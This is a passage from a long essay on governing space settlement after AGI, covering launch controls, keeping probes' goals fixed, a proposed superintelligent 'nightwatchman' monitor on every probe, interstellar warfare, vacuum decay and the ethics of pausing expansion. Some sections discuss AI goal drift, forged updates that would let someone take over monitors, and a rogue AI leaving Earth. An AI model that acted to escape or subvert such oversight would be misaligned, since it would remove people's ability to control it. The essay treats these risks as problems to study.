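That last requirement gives the claims their best chance of being honored. If several governments had to approve what the most powerful AIs were trained to do, each could insist that the systems respect the agreed division, and no single owner could quietly change the instruction. Plan A's mutual inspections might make this possible. If one party had already gained control on Earth, it could decide how much of each claim to honor. Doubt about whether property claims would hold is therefore a reason to worry less about the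 details of the shares and more about who controls the AI when the shares are handed out.

Carson Ezell expects some parts of today's framework for governing space to survive the arrival of AGI, and suggests that space could be a testing ground for methods of governing AI. The record supports only a little optimism. No state has claimed territory on another world since 1967, but none has had much to gain by doing so. Any party can also leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice, which was a short time when industry took decades to build, but an industry that doubled every month would grow 4,000-fold in that year.

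Speed is also a problem for rules that take effect only after a warning sign, such as the limits on settlement that Forethought suggests might start once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. If the space economy doubled every year and Earth's did not grow, governments would have under seven years before it caught up. If it doubled every month, they would have under seven months, and an industry outside their reach might ignore them anyway.

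Rules that apply before launch have the best chance of working. There are few large launch sites, satellites can see all of them, and inspectors could check payloads as they now check nuclear plants. A rule that no machine able to copy itself may leave Earth without the consent of the main powers would be fairly easy to enforce while all such machines start from Earth. It would also protect against an AI acting on its own, which no treaty binds but which would still need a rocket. The United States would have to give up some of the advantage Starship may bring, and it has the most reason to agree now, while it can't be sure of winning.

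## Whether distant settlements could be held to agreed rules

Inspectors at a launch site can check what a probe carries, but they can't follow it. A signal takes 4.2 years to reach the nearest star and 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and a reply takes just as long. Both delays far exceed Kohler's limit of about three months for a working government, so something closer than Earth would have to hold settlers to any agreement.

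### Why orders and punishments arrive too late

Anyone sending an order to Andromeda would be acting on news 2.5 million years old, and the order would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. By then the authority that sent it would almost certainly be gone. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg describes fitting curves to the lifespans of past civilisations and finding that their risk of collapse stays roughly constant as they age, so they have something like a half-life. Even an authority with a half-life of 100,000 years, far longer than any in history, would have only about one chance in a quadrillion of lasting five million years.

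Punishment takes longer still, because ships travel more slowly than news. If a settlement d light years away breaks a rule, and Earth sends a force at a fraction v of light speed, the force arrives after

$$d\left(1 + \frac{1}{v}\right)\ \text{years}$$

If news of a violation travelled home at light speed and a force set out in response at a tenth of that speed, it would reach the nearest star 46 years after the violation. An industry that doubled every year would have doubled 46 times by then. For Andromeda, with a force travelling at half light speed, the delay would be 7.5 million years. Forethought adds that neighbours closer to the offender would have little reason to step in, since each would rather strengthen its own defences and leave the war to others.

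A settlement's rules must therefore be built into the probe or enforced by an authority that travels with it. Either way, the rules must survive the journey and all the copying that follows.

### Keeping a probe's aims fixed

Radiation and wear slowly corrupt stored data. The standard remedy is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose that each bit (a single 0 or 1) has a chance p of flipping between one comparison and the next, independently in each copy. With three copies, the vote gets a bit wrong only if at least two of them flip, which has a probability of

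$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3p^2$$

With five copies, the chance that a majority vote gets a given bit wrong is about 10p³, and with seven it is about 35p⁴. The table assumes that p is one in a million, that the copies vote once a year for a million years, and that the instructions take up 10¹⁶ bits, a little over a million gigabytes.

| Copies | Chance that one vote gets a given bit wrong | Expected wrong bits after a million years |
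|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 30 billion |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 100,000 |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.35 |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.0000013 |

Each extra pair of copies cuts the number of errors by a factor of several hundred thousand. With 13 copies, the chance of even one wrong bit across a fleet of 100 billion probes would be about two in a million.

But the probe has to keep voting during the journey. If it shut down for the whole million years and compared its 13 copies only on arrival, about 30% of the bits would be wrong, because nearly half the bits in each copy would have flipped by then. The copies must also fail independently, because adding more of them would not protect against a fault in the voting circuit that could change them all in the same way.

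Forethought expects backups, error correction and formally verified software to make extremely reliable systems possible. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, but like the vote among copies, it can't establish that the specification was wise. Suppose the designers were mistaken about which machines are conscious, and told the probes to fill planets with machines that feel nothing. Every copy would contain the same mistake, so the vote wouldn't detect it. The vote would also reverse any random change that happened to correct the mistake in one copy.

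A mind that can revise its own goals creates a different problem, because a revision is not a random fault. Copies that learn from the same evidence might all change their goals in the same way, and the vote would then approve the change. If they learned from different evidence, the others might outvote the one copy that had noticed a real mistake. Designers could lock the text of the goals and let the mind learn everything else, but its understanding of the text could still shift. A probe told to protect "people" might keep that word for a billion years while gradually changing its view of who counts as a person.

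So designers can probably prevent accidental drift but would still have to decide how much deliberate change to allow. That decision is harder if the settlers themselves change, as Torres expects, because a rule written for their ancestors may no longer make sense.

### A superintelligent monitor on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI whose only job is to enforce a short universal code. The name refers to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects property, enforces contracts and defends against attack.

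The monitor would make long-distance trades possible. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to run computers that produce as much pleasure as possible, and Andy in Andromeda agrees to run copies of Earl in return. From Earth, computers running copies of Earl might look identical to computers producing pleasure. Even if Earl could tell that Andy was cheating, he would find out only after keeping his side of the bargain for about two million years. A monitor in Andromeda could inspect Andy's computers and make him keep his promise.

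It could also collect taxes for public goods, such as research or defence against aliens, which benefit everyone whether or not they have paid. It would stop settlers from causing vast suffering, which neighbours might be unable to prevent. It would limit wasteful races in which settlers use up much of a star's energy to make their probes slightly faster than a rival's.

To do all this, the monitor would have to remain more powerful than everyone else in the settlement. It would watch large industrial sites and the use of computing power, and make sure that any new superintelligence was either on its side or unable to interfere. No probe could leave without a copy of the monitor on board. Apart from enforcing the code, it would leave people to govern themselves.

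Very slow probes, and those that cannot copy themselves, might not need a monitor. If a probe left at 1 per cent of light speed and a faster craft followed a century later at 10 per cent, the faster craft would catch the probe in about 11 years. But if the speeds were 45 and 50 per cent, with the same head start, catching up would take 900 years and 450 light years of travel, and the probe could have founded many settlements on the way. Forethought therefore wants the monitor in place before the first fast self-copying probe leaves.

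The obvious danger is that one authority would rule everywhere, perhaps permanently. Forethought acknowledges that a code that is too broad or too hard to change could end moral progress, and that dangerous people would get round one that is too narrow or too easy to change. Legitimate authorities could send updates, for example after a vote to ban something new. But an update would take about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and collecting the votes first could take as long. Anyone who learned to forge an update could take over every settlement it reached.

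A flaw in the monitor's design would be just as serious, because every settlement would have the same flaw and nobody would be strong enough to fix it. Forethought considers using different designs in different settlements, but this makes it more likely that at least one design has a fatal flaw. If each design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one of 100 designs has such a flaw is 63 per cent. That might be acceptable if a failure harmed only the settlements using that design, but not if one failed settlement could destroy all the others.

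Another option would be to put three different designs in every settlement and require two to agree before acting. If their flaws were independent, the chance that two or more were flawed would be about 0.03 per cent. But designs from the same research or the same AI would probably share some mistakes. The arrangement would also require that no design become stronger than the other two combined.

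A commenter on Forethought's proposal suggests increasing people's resources tenfold at a time and seeing what goes wrong before leaving the solar system. On Ord's figures, there would be about 13 such steps between today's energy use and an equal share of the Sun's whole output. This would be a good test of whether the code prevented abuse, but it would reveal little about the effects of isolation, because messages within the solar system take only minutes or hours.

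Forethought also suggests that the monitors could switch themselves off once cosmic expansion had carried the settled galaxies out of one another's reach. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the rest. Most of the people who ever lived might live after that point, free of surveillance but also without protection from cruelty in their own galaxy. Forethought says it would probably oppose the scheme if nobody could guarantee that the monitors would enforce only the narrow code. That is the right condition, but proving that it was met would require defining suffering exactly for kinds of mind that don't yet exist.

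### Whether distance protects the defender

The need for such a monitor depends partly on who would win a war between settlements. In a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin presents an analysis from a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge imagines two equally advanced civilisations, each using the energy of a whole galaxy and about as far apart as the Milky Way and Andromeda. Wiblin and Millidge conclude that space is defence-dominant at this scale, meaning that defending territory requires fewer resources than conquering it. If so, whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, and a few million years of settlement could permanently fix the division of the universe.

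Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, expects the opposite, because destruction has always been easier than construction. Nuclear weapons could destroy within an hour countries that took centuries to build. In the same interview, Sandberg says he thinks attackers have the advantage in Earth orbit, where everything is close together, and defenders have it across very large distances. At distances in between, the advantage may shift back and forth as technology improves.

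Lasers are the best weapon for a surprise attack, since nothing can arrive ahead of light to give a warning. Wiblin imagines a galaxy's swarms of solar collectors sending 10³⁵ watts at one target. Blowing Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam would do it in about a thousandth of a second. (Wiblin says a few microseconds, which is a slip.)

Focusing the beam is difficult. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge, points out that light spreads as it travels. For light of wavelength λ from a mirror of width D, the spot at distance L has a radius of about

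$$r = \frac{1.22\,\lambda L}{D}$$

Infrared light from a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide would spread over a spot 29 million kilometres in radius by the time it reached Andromeda. To hit a target a few hundred kilometres across, the mirror would have to be roughly 100 million kilometres wide. The critique's figure for the mirror's width is at least a thousand times larger, which would be right for microwaves but not for infrared. A swarm of mirrors at Mercury's distance from a star would be about wide enough, if they could all stay synchronised to within a fraction of a wavelength.

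Aiming is harder still, because the attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. If a drifting habitat changes its speed by 100 metres per second, less than half the speed of an airliner, after five million years it could be anywhere within 1.7 light years of where the attacker expected it. A beam of 10³⁵ watts spread over that area would be only a tenth as strong as sunlight near Earth. A change of 1 metre per second would not protect the habitat, because the beam could cover every possible position at over 900 times the strength of sunlight near Earth.

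Neighbouring stars have much less protection because the delay is 8.4 years instead of five million. A single swarm using the Sun's whole output could shine about 130 times normal sunlight on everywhere the first habitat might be. To be safe, the habitat would have to change its speed by at least a kilometre per second.

Settlers could therefore defend a galaxy against lasers only if they accepted a less convenient way of using it. A Dyson swarm can't dodge, because it orbits a star that moves predictably. In Wiblin's scenario, defenders would instead extract the hydrogen from their stars and burn it in billions of wandering habitats. Early settlers would probably not have finished doing this, so they would be easiest to attack while they still had few defenses.

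An attacker could also launch solid projectiles, which can steer towards a moving target as they approach. These travel more slowly than light, so a defender who sees the launch has time to prepare. The warning in years is d(1/v − 1), where d is the distance in light years and v is the speed as a fraction of light speed.

| Distance | Warning at 90 per cent of light speed | Warning at 99 per cent |
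|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light years | 5.6 months | 15 days |
| 1,000 light years | 111 years | 10 years |
| 2.5 million light years | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |

The defender only has to blind the projectile and push it off course, not destroy it. One objection, from the anonymous critique, is that deflecting a million-tonne projectile would take about 10²⁰ joules, far more than a gentle nudge. But launching it at 90 per cent of light speed takes about 10²⁶ joules, so the defender would still use only a millionth as much energy as the attacker. The warning times in the table are the best case, since a cold, dark projectile is hard to see after launch.

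The critique finds that defence probably does have the advantage between galaxies, though partly for different reasons than Millidge gives. It also objects that assuming two equal sides makes the result circular. This objection matters less for the first settlers of a galaxy, because they would usually have had longer to grow than anyone arriving later. They could still lose to a latecomer with much better technology, or to one that cared more about destroying them than about taking their territory.

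### Attackers that multiply

A fleet sent to conquer a galaxy has to slow down, and its exhaust would be visible for thousands of years. A single self-copying probe would be much easier to miss. If it reached an empty star system, it could build an industry there and attack from a few light years away, with little delay or warning. Stone takes this danger from Charles Stross, who imagined someone releasing one probe that would copy itself and destroy every technological civilisation it found.

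In a comment under Stone's post, Lukas Finnveden replies that Stross's example concerns civilisations too primitive to fight back, and that an advanced one could find the machines before there were too many. How often it would need to check depends on how fast the machines multiply. If a 500-tonne machine doubled its mass every year, an inspector who arrived after ten years would find about 500,000 tonnes of machinery, which an established civilisation could easily destroy. After 60 years, the machinery would have more mass than Mercury.

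The first settlers could therefore keep their territory against replicators only if they watched all of it, including the systems they weren't using. Leaving much of a galaxy as wilderness would be risky unless somebody guarded it. Arriving first and scattering a few probes across a galaxy would not be enough to hold it. A nightwatchman could do this monitoring, which would make it useful even to settlers who didn't want its rules.

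### One disaster that reaches everyone

Vacuum decay would defeat any of these defences. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* describes it as a change in the Higgs field, which fills all of space. The change would begin by chance at one point and spread as a bubble at almost the speed of light, and matter as we know it could not exist inside. Physicists think this is extremely unlikely to happen naturally, but a sufficiently advanced civilisation might be able to cause it, deliberately or by accident.

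This is the clearest case of the "vulnerable universe hypothesis", Forethought's name for Stone's worry that any one settlement might destroy all the others. Even a tiny risk from each settlement would become a near certainty over enough time. Stone thinks the most likely motive would be a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale.

Ord gives a simple model of the trade-off in a comment under the same post. In each century, every settlement has a chance p of destroying only itself and a chance g of destroying everyone. Survivors can resettle the places that fail, so with n settlements the risk of losing everyone in a century is about

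$$p^{\,n} + 1 - (1-g)^n$$

Ord sets p at 10 per cent and g at one in a million. The risk is then 10 per cent with one settlement and 1 per cent with two. It is lowest with six, at about seven in a million, and then rises to 0.1 per cent with a thousand settlements and 63 per cent with a million. To keep the risk at 1 per cent a century with 100 billion settled systems, g could be no more than one in ten trillion.

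The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if such a weapon is possible. If physics rules it out, no settlement can build one, however many there are. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) surveyed physicists about this in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*. Drawing on the survey, Stone puts the chance that vacuum decay is possible at 50 per cent in his post. Finnveden points out that this figure concerns whether space could decay at all, and that the physicists thought it considerably less likely that technology could trigger the decay.

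Stone answers that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything physics permits. Finnveden offers a counterexample, a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms. Physicists can describe one, but nobody could make it, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. Finnveden's argument is stronger. Forethought cites Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that anyone could ever trigger vacuum decay deliberately. If that is right, even an unlimited number of reckless settlements would carry only about a 25 per cent risk of this disaster.

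Stone's case rests on ten possible threats to a galactic civilisation, including vacuum decay. He guesses how likely each is to be both possible and fatal. If the guesses are independent, there is a 99.6 per cent chance that at least one threat is real. But three (self-copying machines, hostile superintelligence and aliens) are less threatening if defence has the advantage, and a fourth, social collapse, would not necessarily spread. Without those four the figure falls to 71 per cent, and also using Binder's estimate for vacuum decay lowers it to 56 per cent. Most of the remaining risk comes from guesses about speculative physics, such as time travel and collisions with other universes. That is reason enough to investigate before settling billions of stars, but it doesn't make catastrophe nearly certain.

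Sandberg calls vacuum decay a local problem, because the expansion of space would eventually carry other galaxies beyond the bubble's reach. The term understates the danger, since a bubble that started near Earth today would eventually sweep through nearly every galaxy that people could ever reach. According to a commenter on Stone's post, our own group of galaxies will not be fully isolated from the rest for another 100 to 150 billion years.

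A latecomer who could credibly threaten to trigger vacuum decay might demand a share of territory that no army could win, even though carrying out the threat would destroy the territory. The first settlers' only defence would be to stop anyone else from gaining the ability to make that threat. They would then need to control what other settlements built, however well they could protect their own.

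Stone would ban interstellar travel until people have solved this problem. The governing system he describes would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, know every way disaster could occur, see all relevant activity and be impossible to overthrow. He compares building it to creating God. Finnveden is more hopeful because he expects very capable AI to arrive long before interstellar settlement and to have plenty of time to work on solutions.

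Ord suggests the less demanding approach of making sure that almost no settlement could cause such a disaster. Some might contain only machines that gather energy. In others, people might live with simple technology, or in virtual worlds from which they could not affect anything outside. The first settlers could then hold a great deal of space without creating a new independent power at every star. But the people in those settlements would have given up the ability to defend themselves, and they would depend on whoever controlled the machines outside.

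## How to weigh expansion against other outcomes

Learning how to hold distant settlements to any rules could take centuries. Whether that is too long to wait depends on what people would lose by waiting and how they value a settled universe compared with the alternatives. Physics allows a fairly clear estimate of the loss, but the comparison depends on ethics, and the ranking of the alternatives varies widely among serious moral views.

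### What a thousand-year pause would cost

On today's map, the reachable universe's radius of 16.5 billion light years shrinks by about one light year a year. A sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, so the share lost each year is

$$\frac{3 \times 1}{16.5 \times 10^9} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-10}$$

Each year of delay would lose about one part in 5.5 billion of the galaxies within reach, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. A thousand-year pause would lose about one part in 5.5 million, or some 3,000 of the 20 billion or so reachable galaxies. The share is nearly the same for any ship that travels faster than 2 per cent of light speed. The EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste gets a similar figure from a much cruder argument. The universe is roughly 10 billion years old, so one shouldn't expect its natural processes to destroy value much faster than one part in 10 billion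 a year.

Three thousand galaxies is a huge loss in absolute terms, but Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that the relative loss is what matters. By that standard, the pause is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 per cent to 50.00001 per cent. It would also make up for the lost galaxies if it made ships faster by one part in 16.5 million, since the volume they can reach grows with the cube of their speed. Only far longer delays would cause significant relative losses. Waiting 50 million years would lose about 1 per cent of the volume, and waiting a billion years about 20 per cent.

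Stars also burn while nobody uses their light, but this loss is small. Ord estimates that stars will radiate less than a thousandth of their mass as light, whereas dropping matter into a black hole would release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. A civilisation that could do this would lose little by letting the stars burn. It may even have a reason to reach galaxies early and use them late, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy when the surroundings are colder, and in 500 billion years the background temperature of space will be about a trillionth of what it is now. Other limits on computers may make most of that gain unattainable, and some physicists dispute the whole idea. But the deadline applies to reaching galaxies, so people could in principle send probes to hold them and decide later how to use them.

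These figures assume that dark energy, which makes the expansion of space speed up, never changes. Cosmologists have some reason to doubt this. *ΛCDM* (2025) reports that the DESI galaxy survey, combined with other data, gave evidence at 3 to 4 sigma that dark energy varies, below the 5 sigma that physicists usually require for a discovery. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a later result moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the Dark Energy Survey's final results, released in November, also don't quite fit the standard theory.

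In the model of *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026), the acceleration ends between 27 and 92 billion years from now and no galaxy is permanently out of reach. A pause would then use up time but would not put any galaxies out of reach. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions a remote possibility that the universe will eventually collapse, which would impose a deadline. Even if that deadline were only 10 billion years away, a thousand-year pause would take up one ten-millionth of the time left, so little would be lost by pausing on any of these models.

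Rivals could greatly increase the expected loss from the pause. *Space races*, a report on how to settle the universe as fast as possible, examines how the best plan changes if a competitor is expected, whether aliens or another part of one's own civilisation. If the pause carries a one in 1,000 chance that somebody with worthless aims takes everything, the expected loss from that risk is about 5,500 times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach.

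### Four futures, scored four ways

Nobody can measure how good these futures would be, so the numbers that follow are invented to show which assumptions determine how the futures rank. One unit is the happiness on a flourishing Earth of ten billion people. About 10²² star systems are within reach, and each could support ten billion people, in line with Bostrom's cautious estimate for biological people.

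- A flourishing Earth that never expands has 1 unit of happiness and 0.01 units of suffering.
- Quick expansion with mediocre values produces 0.1 units of happiness and 0.01 of suffering in each star system.
- Expansion after long reflection produces 1 unit of happiness and 0.0001 of suffering in each system.
- Expansion by an indifferent AI produces no happiness and 0.001 units of suffering in each system, perhaps in the machines it uses.

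The quick settlers' 0.1 is at the top of MacAskill's range for the share of possible value a surviving civilisation would achieve. All four futures last equally long, which overstates the value of the first, because the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years.

| Future | Total welfare (units) | Diminishing returns (ceiling of 100) | People who exist anyway (good years each) | Priority to preventing suffering (weighted units) |
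|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing Earth, no expansion | 1 | 96 | 1,400 | −9 |
| Quick expansion, mediocre values | 9 × 10²⁰ | 100 | 1,540 | −10²³ |
| Expansion after long reflection | 10²² | 100 | 1,470 | 9 × 10²¹ |
| Expansion by an indifferent AI | −10¹⁹ | −100 | 0 | −10²² |

### Adding up all welfare

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's happiness minus their suffering, wherever and whenever they live. If a good life is worth having, it seems just as worth having when it happens far away, or later, or alongside many others. The view doesn't require happiness to be the only good. Bostrom notes that relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty could take its place, as long as having them doesn't count for less in one person's life because other people have them too.

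Reflection has the highest value in this column, 11 times that of quick expansion, but only if it works. If an attempt at reflection had less than a 9 per cent chance of success and produced nothing if it failed, quick expansion would be the better choice. If the quick settlers produced 0.5 units of happiness per system instead of 0.1, the attempt would need at least a 49 per cent chance of success. If they produced only 0.1 units but suffering per system rose more than tenfold, the suffering would exceed the happiness, and staying on Earth would be better than quick expansion.

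The main difficulty with the total view is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Space expansion makes this less hypothetical. If settlers filled every star system with people whose lives were a trillionth as good as those on a flourishing Earth, total wellbeing would still be ten billion times Earth's.

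Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion and blame the discomfort on people's poor grasp of large numbers. Others count a new life as an improvement only if it is better than some threshold. If the threshold is a tenth of the welfare of a person on the flourishing Earth, the quick settlers, at 0.09 units per system, fall just short, so their future scores −10²⁰ and ranks below staying home. But this view counts some lives as a loss even though they are good for the people living them. It also implies that adding a few tormented people can be better than adding a great many whose lives fall slightly below the threshold. No theory of population avoids every result of this kind, so the repugnant conclusion counts seriously against the total view but does not refute it.

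The ranking is also sensitive to discounting, which gives later welfare less weight. At a rate r, a thousand-year pause multiplies the value of everything after it by e^(−1000r). Quick expansion overtakes reflection when

$$e^{-1000r} < 0.09, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad r > 0.24\ \text{per cent a year}$$

Bostrom thinks his conclusion could survive some discounting, and for pauses of a few years it can. But almost any discount rate economists use would rule out a pause of a thousand years. It is reasonable to discount for the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit, but that rate is an estimate of risk and should fall if the world becomes safer. Discounting welfare only because it comes later is much harder to defend. At 1 per cent a year, one death now would count as much as about 22,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

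### When more adds less

Many people feel that a flourishing Earth would already be nearly as good as things can get. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a test. Would any future, however wonderful, be worth a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction if the alternative were a guaranteed utopia of a hundred billion happy people? Most would say no, and a ceiling on value explains why. The second column uses the curve

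$$V = 100 \tanh(2N)$$

where N is total welfare in units. The curve rises steeply at first and flattens near 100, and the factor of 2 gives Earth a score of 96.

On these numbers expansion adds only four points, so staying home is better if expanding carries more than about a 4 per cent chance of ending in nothing, or a 2 per cent chance of producing the indifferent AI's future. The total view, by contrast, would give up a flourishing Earth for a one in 900 chance of the reflective future, even if failure meant the indifferent AI's future. The result depends just as much on where the ceiling is set, which here is close to the value of one good planet. If it were set at the value of a thousand galaxies, Earth would score almost nothing and this column would rank the futures much as the total view does.

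A ceiling makes the value of an act depend on people the act cannot affect. If aliens elsewhere already enjoyed 10²⁵ units of welfare, all four futures would score 100 on this curve, and there would be no reason to save Earth. A curve that flattens more gradually has a different problem. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that anything people do is a small change against a very large background population, and a curve is nearly straight over small changes. Someone who holds this view would then act much as they would under the total view.

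It is also hard to believe that the badness of suffering has a limit. Imagine a solar system full of beings in agony, and a technology that would either end their civilisation painlessly or make it ten times larger. If ten times the agony is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of a painless end exceeds 90 per cent. (*Beyond Existential Risk* gives the condition as a chance below 10 per cent, apparently because the two outcomes were swapped.) Most people would want good odds of a painless end before taking the gamble, which suggests that badness keeps growing with the number of beings who suffer.

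If so, the ceiling should apply only to the good. Earth would still score about 94, but even the reflective future, with 10¹⁸ units of suffering against at most 100 points of good, would be far worse than extinction. Under this version, a chance of more than about one in 10²² that somebody fills the universe with misery would make human survival bad in expectation. People who like a ceiling because it makes a quiet utopia good enough may not want to accept these conclusions.

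### Those alive now

The third column uses the person-affecting view, on which creating extra people has no value. This fits the idea that morality is about doing things for people, and that people who are never created don't miss out. The scores start from Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years for a life with medicine that prevents ageing, and assume that resources from space make each year 10% better. If settlement is quick, people would have those resources at once. After a thousand-year pause, about half of the people now alive would still be there to use them.

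This is the only column in which quick expansion ranks first on its own, and its lead is small. If resources from space added nothing to existing people's lives, all three human futures would tie. The scope of the pause matters far more. If people postponed superintelligence as well as the probes, and the medicine had to wait for it, reflection would fall from 1,470 years to about 40. If an indifferent AI happened to spare Earth and share its medicine, the score for that outcome would rise from zero to 1,400 years, the same as for the flourishing Earth.

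The main difficulty with this view is that almost any large decision changes who is born. Bostrom points out in a note that, on this view, the effects of such a decision on most future people therefore provide no general moral reason for or against it. The quick settlers' 10²⁰ units of suffering would count for nothing, because the sufferers would not otherwise have existed. Most people drawn to the view can't accept that, so they add that creating a miserable life is wrong even though failing to create a happy one isn't. With that addition, nearly any settlement on a cosmic scale looks bad, because its happy lives can't offset its miserable ones.

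### Putting suffering first

A person in severe pain has an urgent claim to relief, while nobody complains about not having been created. The fourth column therefore counts a unit of suffering a thousand times as heavily as a unit of happiness. Reflection still comes first, because it has 10,000 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. If suffering counted more than about 10,000 times as much, reflection's value would fall below zero and the flourishing Earth would come first. Anyone who holds that no amount of happiness can make up for torture gives suffering even more weight than that.

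At the same weight, the indifferent AI ranks above the quick human settlers. This holds for any weight above about 11, but the ranking reverses if the AI's machines suffer ten times as much as the table assumes. Nobody knows enough about machine suffering to rule that out.

At a weight of a thousand, even the flourishing Earth scores −9, so an empty planet would be better. This is the standard objection to the view, and it is a strong one. Hardly anybody thinks it would be better to painlessly end a world of wonderful lives because a few of its people sometimes suffer. Defenders can reply that killing people is wrong for reasons other than the sum of welfare, and that in practice violence would lose them the cooperation they need to reduce suffering. Both are sensible reasons not to act on the ranking, but neither changes it.

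### If no single view seems certain

Someone unsure which view is right needs a way to compare the columns, which use different units. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists several methods. One sets each view's best possible outcome at 1 and its worst at 0. If we apply this method to only the four futures here, weight each view equally, and make the top score 100 instead of 1, reflection scores 99, the flourishing Earth 70, quick expansion 52 and the indifferent AI 21.

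Reflection does so well partly because its inputs are for an attempt that succeeds. If failure led to the indifferent AI's future, reflection would need a 63 per cent chance of success to beat staying on Earth for good, and a 40 per cent chance to beat quick expansion.

Another method gives something ordinary, such as avoiding a stubbed toe, the same value under every view. The views with the largest numbers then dominate, and the ceiling view and the existing-people view hardly affect the ranking. Quick expansion would rank below Earth unless the reader thought the total view more than about 110 times as likely as the suffering view. There is no agreed way to choose between the methods. But in these examples, successful reflection ranks first under both, and the views disagree much more about quick expansion.

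### Tiny chances of enormous value

On the total view, if failure meant an empty universe, a one in 10²¹ chance of the reflective future would be worth ten flourishing Earths. People could then justify sacrificing a good world for a project that would almost certainly fail. Philosophers call accepting such trades fanaticism. A related puzzle is the St Petersburg game, in which a prize doubles each time a coin lands tails and is paid out at the first heads. The game's expected value is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay everything they own to play.

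One proposal is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, say one in a billion, but small risks accumulate. If eight billion people each did something with a one in eight billion chance of destroying the world, each could ignore the risk, yet together they would have a 63 per cent chance of destroying it. Anyone who refuses long odds must also choose an arbitrary point at which to stop. In a series of trades that each lower the chance of a prize by 1 per cent and multiply the prize by ten, every trade looks excellent, but after about 3,400 of them the chance of winning anything is one in a quadrillion.

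A ceiling on value avoids fanaticism about good outcomes but has the drawbacks already described. The more practical reply is that decisions about space needn't involve such small chances. If 10,000 people working on the rules for expansion could together raise the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point, each would contribute about one in a million on average. People buy smoke alarms to guard against risks of about that size. The objection is weak when a project's defenders can explain how it would work, though it is strong when they point only to the value at stake.

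### Effects that may fade or point the wrong way

A different doubt is whether anything done now would still make a difference in the far future. Suppose that settlers spread at a tenth of light speed, that a choice today makes each settled system slightly better, and that each year there is a chance r of something wiping out the improvement everywhere. With 10,000 systems within 100 light years, 10,000 × (t/1,000)³ systems are settled after t years. The expected number of system-years that benefit is

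$$\int_0^\infty 10^4 \left(\frac{t}{1000}\right)^3 e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{6 \times 10^{-5}}{r^4}$$

If r is 1 per cent, the choice improves about 6,000 system-years, compared with 100 years if people stay on Earth. If r is 0.1 per cent, it improves 60 million system-years. We don't know r, and a tenfold error in it changes the answer 10,000-fold. If there is even a one in a million chance that an effect lasts ten billion years across all 10²² systems, that chance adds 10²⁶ expected system-years and outweighs everything else. The case for caring about the far future can therefore come to depend on a tiny probability without anybody noticing.

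*Beyond Existential Risk* replies that lasting effects may be fairly likely, because some arrangements made this century could last indefinitely. Its examples are a permanent world government, the legal rights of digital minds and the division of space. If the chance of such a lock-in is 10 per cent, the argument doesn't rely on a tiny probability. But the calculation takes that chance as an input, so the figure has to come from a judgement about AI and institutions.

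Even if effects last, people may not know whether they will be good. Paying for a self-sufficient settlement might save humanity from a disaster on Earth, or it might start a rapid expansion guided by mediocre values. We can't assume that these possibilities cancel out, because there are real but very different reasons on each side and no good way to weigh them. That assumption is reasonable when we have no particular reason to expect either outcome, such as whether leaving home a minute later will cause or prevent some remote accident.

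A more modest reply is that longtermism doesn't require every decision to depend on the next billion years. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) notes that the standard case for it concerns a small set of risks and choices. The rules for the first self-copying probes could belong in that set, while the funding of most space missions does not. Uncertainty of this kind also favours reversible decisions, since a thousand years of study might settle whether an effect is good, but too late to change a probe already in flight.

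### What those who stay are owed

Some people won't want to leave, and expansion could harm them. A swarm of collectors might shade Earth or warm it with waste heat, and whoever owned the swarm would have overwhelming power over the planet. Those who stay didn't agree to any of this. At the least they could reasonably ask for a say before it begins, and for a share of the solar system that nobody may take. On Ord's figures for power, permanently reserving some or all of the light nearby would cost very little of the whole:

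- The sunlight that reaches Earth is 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of the output of all reachable galaxies.
- The Sun's whole output is 10⁻²⁰.
- The Milky Way's output is 10⁻⁹.

Giving up the Sun loses the same share as starting expansion about two milliseconds late, and giving up the Milky Way loses the same share as starting about five and a half years late. A reserve is therefore a precaution that sacrifices almost nothing for anyone who is unsure about the ceiling. Keeping the Sun for Earth loses one part in 10²⁰ if the total view is right, and it protects nearly everything if a flourishing Earth really is worth 96 points out of 100.

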